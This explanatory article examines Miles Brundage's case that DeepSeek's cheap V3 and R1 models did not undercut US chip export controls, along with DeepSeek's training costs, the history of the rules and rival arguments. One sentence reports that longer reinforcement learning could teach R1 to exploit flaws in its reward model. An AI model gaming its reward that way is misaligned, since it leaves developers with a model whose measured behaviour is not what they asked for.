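# Miles Brundage's argument that DeepSeek's cheap models did not undercut chip export controls

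## DeepSeek's models, the US chip controls and the dispute of January 2025

In late January and early February 2025, Miles Brundage defended chip export controls, the US rules that have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that roughly matched the best system OpenAI then had on the market and seemed to have cost very little to build. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Brundage replied that having more chips is still an advantage when training becomes cheaper.

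### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. The fund supplied DeepSeek with hardware as well as money. By mid-2022 it had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the world's most advanced AI chips, and only four other companies in China had as many, according to Gregory Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

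Researchers call the computing power used to train or run a model "compute", and often count it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Most of a language model's training compute goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. The developer has the model guess what comes next in a passage and adjusts its parameters, or internal numbers, after each mistake. After billions of corrections, the model has learned grammar, a good deal about the world and some rudimentary reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic required. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company rated the model's performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o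 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of that year.

R1 came out on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by taking the pretrained base of V3 and applying reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. The company described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the simplest version is an experimental model called R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and assigned a reward, and DeepSeek then scored every answer against the others in its group:

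score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, ignoring a second reward for correct formatting. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but over 10,400 training steps, with 512 answers per step, its answers grew longer and it went back to check its own work more often. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

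R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it learned, mainly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its method in detail. Ball (2025) reported in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that R1 matched or came close to o1 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's parameters, and it charged about one twenty-seventh as much for using R1 as OpenAI charged for o1.

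Models of this sort shift part of the computing from training to use. Inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, grows with longer reasoning, more attempts at each problem and more users. For example, when DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each AIME problem many times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. This required no further training but many times the computation per question.

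DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable one. It distilled R1's reasoning into six smaller models of between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, some of which run on a good laptop. Ball suspected that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models, since V3 frequently identified itself as a model made by OpenAI, which suggests that its training data included some of OpenAI's outputs.

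### The $5.6 million figure

The training cost that newspapers repeated in January 2025 came from the V3 report and applies only to V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on that cluster, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Two shorter stages followed, one to let the model handle longer documents and one to make it a usable assistant. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

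| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
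| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The figures in the lower half of the table were not part of the January debate, because DeepSeek published them only in a later version of its paper. Ball noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew what R1 had cost. The figures show that the reinforcement learning behind R1 took about a twentieth of the chip-hours that V3 had taken. Such training is cheap only for a developer that already has a model like V3 to start from.

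DeepSeek disclosed in the V3 report that the sum covers the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one component of a model to see what it contributes. Allen's testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek* (2025), put the number of earlier experiments in the hundreds. Allen also told the committee that the figure left out post-training, but it does include $10,000 for V3's own post-training. Ball described $5.5 million as a marginal cost, the price of one more run for a company that already has its chips, data centre and engineers. The compute-policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in January 2025 that the figure also left out the cost of acquiring data.

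Estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware are far larger and much less certain. Allen reported for CSIS that the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H800 and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That spending is nearly 300 times the V3 figure, but servers last for years and support many training runs, experiments and users. Much of the surprise in January came from comparing DeepSeek's cost for a single run with American budgets that covered much more. For instance, McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, compared "under $6 million" with the reported cost of developing o1 and put it at 3% to 5% of that cost. The $6 million covered only V3's final run, and V3, unlike o1, is not a reasoning model.

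### The chip rules from 2022 to January 2025

The United States first imposed the controls on 7 October 2022. They barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for total processing power and interconnect speed, which is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly share results, and slow connections leave them idle. The rule covered the A100 and its successor, the H100. Officials expected Chinese buyers to resort to the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a better chip that complied.

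Nvidia needed far less time because it builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses that let it switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses on the A100 to cut the interconnect speed below the limit without reducing the chip's processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, took some minor redesign. Both were legal, and an enormous number went to China over the following year, though there are no exact figures. Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023.

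This episode shaped DeepSeek's engineering. Much of the V3 report describes ways to keep chips calculating while data travels between them, as one would expect from a team with fast processors and slow links. The industry analyst Ben Thompson took this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s, as it said. Some Chinese media nevertheless reported that the company had trained R1 on H100s, which it could not have obtained legally. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek would have had reason to hide this if it were true, and the question remained open.

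The Commerce Department closed the gap on 17 October 2023 with rules announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The rules dropped interconnect speed as a test. As the law firm Hughes Hubbard explained in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old threshold for processing power or a new one for performance density, roughly its processing power relative to its size. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the rule with more, smaller chips. The A800 and H800 failed the new tests, which ended their legal sale to China.

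Nvidia again designed a chip that complied with the controls, the H20, which is weaker for training but still useful for running models. It was on sale in China when R1 appeared, and Heim and Huang were already urging the US government to address it. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* describes the government's later decisions on the chip as "seesawing". In January 2025 the controls were more than two years old, but the version that covered the H800 had been in force for about 15 months, and DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that the first version allowed.

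### The reaction to R1

For a week R1 was mainly a topic among AI specialists. By 26 January DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded on Apple's US store, and the stock market reacted on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping close to $600 billion off its value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history up to then, according to NBC DFW. That afternoon the Nasdaq index was down more than 3%. Broadcom, another chip designer, had lost over 19%, and among power companies, Constellation Energy had lost a fifth and Vistra more than a quarter. Power companies' shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected AI to need vast new data centres, which they now doubted.

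Little of the information was new that Monday. V3's training cost had been public for a month, and DeepSeek had published test results for a preview of R1 in November. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1's release "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one. Others dismissed the results as Chinese propaganda. Allen called that simply false, because American researchers had already reproduced part of the work. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by March.

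The policy debate outlasted the fall in share prices. According to Allen, many commentators in both countries claimed that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI and that DeepSeek had proved developers do not need huge numbers of advanced chips. These claims lead to different policies. If the controls failed because they allowed sales of the H800, the remedy is a tighter rule, but a tighter rule achieves nothing if advanced chips no longer matter much. Allen saw some merit in the first claim and rejected the second. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which appeared two days after the sell-off, argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity was pushing its engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which disagreed, reported that some people now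 wanted the controls lifted altogether.

### Brundage and the two texts

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities), according to *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. Brundage left to work on AI policy independently, planning to cover subjects including compute governance (policy that steers AI by controlling or monitoring access to computing power), and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

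Brundage replied to critics of the controls in two short texts. One is an interview with Jordan Schneider, the host of *ChinaTalk*, which Schneider (2025) published on 25 January as *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*. They recorded it the day before, so it predates the fall in Nvidia's shares. Brundage had been provoked by an op-ed, which the interview does not identify, arguing that export controls do not matter because DeepSeek had managed with a small compute budget. The other text is an essay, *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, which Brundage published on Substack on 2 February after offering it to several newspapers. It covers more ground than the interview. In it, Brundage calls for well-enforced export controls but also maintains that the United States will not have a monopoly on superhuman AI.

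## Brundage's case that more chips still give an advantage

Brundage's argument, pieced together from the interview and the essay, has four steps. First, DeepSeek wants more chips than it has. Second, R1 is an early product of a method that improves with more compute. Third, even if every company had the same model, the one with the most chips could run the most copies of it. The fourth step, the only one about the controls themselves, is that a policy can fall short of its aims without doing more harm than good.

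### DeepSeek's own wish for more chips

Brundage agreed with the critics that a chip shortage had pushed DeepSeek to find efficient methods, perhaps sooner than American companies would have. But coping well with a shortage is different from benefiting from it. If having fewer chips led to better AI, Brundage told Schneider, the United States should take chips away from its own companies. DeepSeek would not willingly give up half of its chips, let alone nine-tenths.

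The main evidence in the interview is a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang spoke to a Chinese business outlet in July 2024, and Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2024) published a translation as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. When asked about plans to raise money, Liang said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This was half a year before R1, so Liang was not taking a side in the January dispute. Liang's next answer supports Brundage's case less. Liang said that more investment does not mean more innovation, because otherwise the big firms would already have monopolised innovation.

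Liang also estimated that China's best methods needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to reach the same result. Model design and training accounted for a factor of two, and less efficient use of data for another factor of two. Heim and Huang cited the estimate as a fourfold compute disadvantage, but Liang was describing less efficient methods, not a smaller stock of chips. DeepSeek was working to close the gap, and it released V3 five months later. The estimate helps to explain why DeepSeek was so short of chips in mid-2024, but it is a poor guide to the company's position after V3.

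Liang's remark shows that chips are useful to DeepSeek, which is enough to answer an op-ed claiming that they hardly matter. But most companies want more of anything useful that they cannot freely buy, so the remark does not show how much the shortage slows DeepSeek or whether the delay justifies the sales that American chipmakers lose. Someone can therefore accept everything Brundage said about chips and still doubt the policy. Ball, who is sceptical of the controls, kept these questions separate. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* (2025), Ball denied both that R1 showed the controls to be failing and that it made compute unimportant.

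### An early step in a method that scales

Brundage compared R1 and o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which could translate and summarise a little, but not reliably. He saw R1 as one of the first reasoning models that work, and thought much better ones would come from applying the same simple idea with more compute. DeepSeek had matched o1, but Brundage did not expect it to advance beyond o1 as fast as OpenAI, which had far more chips.

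The essay refers to graphs from DeepSeek and OpenAI. DeepSeek's graph shows R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rising, with and without voting. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two graphs of o1's accuracy on the same competition, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used in answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute. OpenAI's other figures give a sense of how much more compute higher accuracy takes. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000.

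These graphs support Brundage's claim that the method improves with scale. They also show that each further gain takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company with somewhat fewer chips than its rival may be only slightly behind. The graphs cover mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. DeepSeek used a second model to reward answers that people would prefer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training could teach R1 to exploit flaws in the reward. More chips would not have removed that obstacle. In software engineering, by contrast, slow evaluation had kept DeepSeek from doing much reinforcement learning, so the method still had room to grow there.

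R1's early place on the curve also helps to explain how DeepSeek caught up so cheaply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor, argued in late January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was then enough for huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model. DeepSeek's later figure for R1, about $0.3 million on top of V3, is consistent with his account. Amodei expected this opportunity to disappear as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. The steep part of the curve may be short for everyone, though. The research group Epoch AI expected in *How far can reasoning models scale* that compute for reasoning training would eventually grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year,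 and that progress might slow too.

### When everyone becomes more efficient

At OpenAI, Brundage had seen competitors match each new model, usually within months and at most within a few years. They paid much less because they could use methods that other researchers had published. But the companies with the most compute then applied the same savings to their next training runs.

Researchers had already described this pattern. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) distinguished two effects of needing less data, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied the distinction to compute. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in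 2021. The performance effect is that developers with the most compute can reach a higher level than before. In the model that Pilz and colleagues use, better methods raise performance at every compute budget, so the same improvement produces both effects.

In an example with invented numbers, one lab has 10 units of compute, another has 1, and both become ten times more efficient. The table shows what each can do, measured in units of compute at the old efficiency.

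| | Larger lab | Smaller lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| After the improvement | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |

The smaller lab can now build anything the larger one could build before. A newspaper could truthfully report that the smaller lab had matched the larger lab's model at a tenth of the cost. But the larger lab can now build something better, and the ratio of their computing power has not changed.

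How much a ratio of 10 to 1 matters depends on how much the extra compute improves performance. If every tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount, the larger lab stays ahead by that amount. If performance has a ceiling, the smaller lab catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits neared such a ceiling in the early 2000s, when they passed 99% accuracy. If some important ability appears only at 50 units of compute, only the larger lab will have it for a time.

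If budgets stay fixed and the labs share methods, the smaller lab reaches the larger one's old level once efficiency has improved tenfold. Amodei guessed that the compute needed for a given result was falling about fourfold a year, which makes the delay about 20 months. At the slower rate that RAND cites for algorithms alone, a halving every eight months, the delay is about 27 months. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the lead that a given advantage in chips provides.

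The illustration also assumes that both labs gain equally. If only the smaller lab had found the new methods, the two would now be level. DeepSeek published much of what it had learned, so American companies could use it. They share less of their own work. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's. Even so, OpenAI's brief announcement of o1 was enough to prompt many similar projects, including R1.

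Some defenders of the controls claimed more than this reasoning supports. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* argues that DeepSeek's advances make compute "more important, not less". The performance effect alone does not support that, because it leaves the larger lab's advantage the same size as before. Compute becomes more important only if it has a new use, and the article's second argument identifies one, since reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer.

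### Many copies of the same model

In the third step of his argument, Brundage conceded nearly everything to the critics. He supposed that developers had built the best possible reasoning model and distilled it into the smallest version that keeps its intelligence, and that both China and the United States had it. Chips would still matter, he argued, because people would want to use the model for cybersecurity, homework and curing cancer all at once, and to make hundreds or thousands of attempts at the hardest problems. He compared this to having more Einsteins, or an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute.

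The case is simpler when a model runs on many separate jobs, because ten times the chips can do roughly ten times the work, whether or not any single answer improves. Heim and Huang reported that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on running models for users, even before reasoning models raised the amount needed per answer. They added that a compute shortage affects some uses more than others, since mass surveillance needs a great deal of compute and a task for a single user may need very little.

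Repeated attempts at one problem depend on stricter conditions. As a second illustration, suppose that a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one right answer, and 100 give 99.4%. With ten times the compute, a developer can almost certainly solve a problem that the same model would probably fail to solve in ten attempts.

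This works only if someone can recognise the right answer. If a model is right 5% of the time, and an automatic checker accepts every right answer but also one in 20 wrong ones, only about half of the accepted answers are right, however many attempts the model makes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of competition mathematics problems for which a small model produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, but the usual ways of picking an answer without an automatic checker stopped improving at around 100. Voting can even do harm. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that sound checkers exist for a few kinds of work, such as formal proofs, but not for most tasks.

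The 5% must also be the model's chance of solving the particular problem it is given. A model that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but 100 attempts at each problem would not help it solve any more of them.

Where the conditions hold, the gains can be large. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's grading identified the correct programs.

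Longer reasoning also reduces the number of copies that a set of chips can run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A thief who stole such a model would still have to pay to run it. This strengthens Brundage's point, although Ord notes that many methods of using extra inference compute reach a plateau. The number of chips is only a rough guide to how many copies a country can run, because some chips are much better suited to the job. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

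### Imperfect and counterproductive policies

Brundage ended the interview by distinguishing policies that work imperfectly from policies that backfire. Critics who cited DeepSeek were often pointing to imperfections. The controls had not stopped Chinese AI, and in some cases they had encouraged efficiency. They would have backfired only if they had left China better off than it would have been without them, and Brundage saw no evidence of that. Brundage was unsure whether the controls had led China to invest more in making its own chips, but thought that even if they had been a mistake, that would not settle what to do next.

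The distinction is sound, but it does not answer every critic. Four days after the interview appeared, Brookings suggested that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, which is the claim that they backfire. Brundage had said in the interview that they were still slowing China down. Neither the interview nor the essay measures the slowdown, which would require estimating what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted access to chips. "Not counterproductive" is also a low standard, because a policy could delay China a little and still do harms that outweigh the benefit of the delay.

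### What Brundage concedes

Much of the essay is about what the controls cannot do. Brundage argues that building AI at or above human level takes only scale (compute and data worth millions to billions of dollars) and skill (dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers). Because there is no secret ingredient, he expects that the United States will not have a monopoly on superhuman AI. He thinks China is too far along in making chips to be stopped without a war that would ruin both sides, and that even second place would bring it "very powerful military and economic capabilities". He also thinks the controls might help Chinese companies dominate open-source AI, since they have learned to think about efficiency because chips are scarce.

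For these reasons, Brundage wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety while competing with it. The two countries could work together to measure dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and share what they learn about keeping advanced systems under human control. They could also negotiate rules for military AI.

If rivals usually match a new model within months, a lead in chips does not keep them from having the best models for long. It more reliably provides the ability to run those models on a larger scale. Brundage emphasized this more a few months later in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, observing that algorithms spread much more easily than hardware and that someone who stole o1 could not run it on the scale that OpenAI does.

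Brundage also saw room to improve the controls. In the interview, Brundage objected to a choice between letting Nvidia sell whatever it liked and cutting China off completely, because AI has legitimate uses there. Finer-grained controls might restrict certain technologies to civilian use, perhaps with the help of trackers on chips. But they would require a properly staffed Commerce Department, and Brundage said the department could barely update its rules fast enough to keep up with Nvidia's newest products. The essay calls on Congress and the White House to give the department's Bureau of Industry and Security the money, technical help and political support to enforce the rules and update them quickly.

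### Where Amodei and RAND claim more

In his essay, Amodei shared much of Brundage's reasoning. He treated V3 as an expected point on a falling cost curve and predicted that companies would spend any savings on training better models. But he expected far more from the controls. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, he argued, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a time, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He called well-enforced controls "the only thing" that could prevent China from getting those chips. Brundage also acknowledged that automated research might give the United States dramatically better models, but he did not expect a monopoly, and his case for controls did not depend on one.

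Brundage believed that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to be efficient. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause, because DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips and was not much more constrained than American companies. If Amodei is right, that weakens both the charge that the controls backfired and Brundage's claim that they were already slowing DeepSeek down. Heim and Huang thought it was too early to call the controls ineffective, because Chinese companies were still using data centres built before the restrictions. They expected the real test to come when those data centres needed replacing.

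Heim and Ashley Lin replied to the critics for RAND on 5 February. Heim had co-written the 2023 paper on the access and performance effects, so the reply's use of these effects is not independent support for them. Lin and Heim rejected more firmly than Brundage the idea that scarcity helps innovation. They argued that if scarcity helped, startups with little compute would be leading the field. This is a weak test, because startups usually also lack money, data and staff.

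Lin and Heim's strongest argument is that an earlier ban on the H800 would have forced DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. By that ratio, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s to finish in the same two months, assuming that processing power was the only limit. That would have made V3 much more expensive, though not impossible for a company with DeepSeek's reported resources. Lin and Heim described the controls as cumulative constraints, not absolute barriers, and wanted the government to stop sales of the H20 as well.

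## The case that efficiency makes chip controls futile

Lin and Heim, writing for RAND, argued that V3 would have been much harder to train on H20s. But Tencent, the Chinese games and social media company, had already trained a large model on H20s and released it in November 2024, two months before R1. Tencent's model was in one way better evidence for critics of the controls than V3, because the H20 complied with the rules even after the government tightened them in October 2023.

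### Better software on weaker chips

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the code that Tencent published with its Hunyuan-Large model. The model has 389 billion parameters, uses 52 billion of them for each token, and outperformed other open models of the time on several standard tests. Tencent wrote in the project's documentation that it had used H20s.

Tencent used several techniques to get the most out of these chips. It built the model as a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which are used for each token. It did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100. It also split the model across many chips that exchanged data directly, without going through each server's main processor. Gupta and colleagues concluded that advances like these had reduced the advantage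 the United States expected from controlling hardware.

V3 seemed to be more dramatic evidence for the same point. DeepSeek trained it in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, while Meta used 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that performed no better. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, treat this 11-to-1 ratio as a rough estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency gain. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many. Meta could have built a mixture of experts too, since researchers had published the idea years earlier.

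That is also the best reply to the argument from Hunyuan-Large. A company with H100s can use all of Tencent's techniques too, and software that speeds up both chips does not close the gap between them. Gupta and colleagues themselves describe 16-bit training as standard practice.

### How far the H20 falls short

The size of that gap is in dispute. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, while RAND put the H100 ahead by a factor of 6.7, but the two figures measure different things.

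The first figure comes from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, which reports one result from Geekbench 6, a general test of graphics chips. The H20 scored 71% as many points as one version of the H100 and 88% as many as another. Mujtaba offered this only as a hint of how the chip would perform in AI work. The second figure, from RAND, is a ratio of peak arithmetic speeds and agrees with the 6.68 in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), which comes from Nvidia's own specifications. Training is mostly arithmetic, so RAND's figure is the better guide to it, although chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice.

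When a chip runs a finished model, it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. The H20's memory is fast and large (96 gigabytes, against the usual 80 on an H100). *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. So although relying on the H20 was a serious handicap in training, it was not one in running models, which Brundage expected to matter more and more.

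Tencent could make up for slow chips by using more of them or by training for longer. A separate US rule restricts the export of chips for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, about 2,700 chips in the case of H20s. According to *The H20 Problem*, a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), training Hunyuan-Large on a cluster below that limit would have taken at least four months. IFP suspected that Tencent had used a larger cluster.

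### Whether the early rules were a fair test

Defenders of the controls replied that V3 and R1 were evidence only about weak rules. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and IFP estimates the chip was on the market for nearly seven months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) adds that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Because the performance limit stays fixed while chips improve, the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy should grow.

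This reply works for V3 but not for Hunyuan-Large, because the H20 complied with the tightened rules. The defenders answered that those rules were also too weak, and wanted the government to stop H20 sales. Gupta and colleagues had named their paper after this cycle, in which the government lowers the limit, Nvidia designs a chip just below it, and Chinese companies learn to use the new chip well. They doubted that another round would end differently, since Nvidia has so much to gain from the Chinese market.

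If defenders of the controls treat every Chinese success as a reason for a tighter rule, no result can count against the policy. They did make one prediction that could fail. Like Heim and Huang, the Foundation for American Innovation expected the American advantage to show once China's older chips needed replacing. But the U.S. government kept changing the rules in the meantime. It moved to block H20 exports shortly after IFP's report appeared, then lifted the ban (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*). According to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, it announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

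Gupta and colleagues also found that Tencent had used A100s for an image generator and that a related team had used H100s for a model that generates video games. They could document only small numbers of chips (eight H100s, for example), and Chinese companies could buy A100s legally before October 2022. Restricted chips do reach China, so enforcement is imperfect. But this evidence counts against the claim that software makes up for weaker chips, because if it did, Chinese companies would have little reason to seek out restricted ones.

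### Scarcity, innovation and lost sales

John Villasenor, whose Brookings article suggested that the controls speed up China's progress, added that American companies are under less pressure to be efficient because they can fill another building with chips. He also expected China to eventually make its own leading chips. Its companies would then have plentiful hardware as well as the methods they learned during the shortage.

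Brundage and the Foundation for American Innovation accept that scarcity produced some efficiency. Showing that it left China better off overall takes much more evidence, because the gains have to outweigh the lost chips. If the controls leave a company with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, it needs methods four times as efficient as those it would have found anyway to make up for the lost compute. To gain on its American rivals, it also has to keep those methods secret, and DeepSeek published many of its own.

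AI was becoming more efficient long before the controls, so chip scarcity can explain only the progress beyond that trend. RAND notes that American companies with plenty of chips were also producing small, cheap models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. At RAND's rate of one halving every eight months, an 11-fold saving would take about 28 months, but V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B. Llama is a poor baseline for judging how much progress sped up, however, because its design was unusually expensive to train. The Foundation for American Innovation thought DeepSeek's gains were within the range that informed observers expected.

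A chip shortage also leads to fewer discoveries, because researchers try many ideas for each one that works, and they can try fewer with fewer chips. Villasenor's article relies on a single company and does not estimate what it would have achieved with more chips. The article makes a good case that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but not that China was better off as a result.

The commercial objection applies regardless of who is ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly opposed the controls. The company had orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to IFP. Villasenor argued that overly broad controls cost American companies sales like these and do little for American leadership in AI.

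IFP replied that Nvidia could not make enough chips for its existing customers. Huang had said manufacturing capacity was the real constraint, and the four largest cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Nvidia could therefore use the capacity reserved for H20s to make better chips for American buyers.

This is a good answer while the chip shortage lasts. But a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei and to write software for Huawei's chips. Gupta and colleagues considered software the biggest obstacle to China's use of its own hardware, so a ban could help China overcome it. IFP expected this to be slow, because Huawei might have stockpiled enough components for only about a million of its best chips. The controls may therefore cost Nvidia little at first but much more later, when it has a stronger competitor.

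### Small systems as weapons

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that the controls target the wrong thing. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, so restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. They give small-scale counterexamples. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on Nvidia modules about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed for training software to recognise radar and missile equipment on the destroyers of the United States and its allies.

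Systems like these can change a war because they are cheap. If a drone worth thousands of dollars can reliably destroy equipment worth millions, the side with the expensive equipment cannot keep replacing it. China could benefit from such systems without matching American spending on data centres.

Gupta and Reddie also blame the focus on compute for the instability of US policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that extended chip controls to much of the world. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. Because nobody had defined the harm the rules were meant to prevent, the department did not have to show that dropping them was safe. Gupta and Reddie would instead define weaponisation by what people intend to do with a system and what it can demonstrably do. Government evaluators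 would test AI systems on specific dangerous tasks and revise the hardware limits based on the results.

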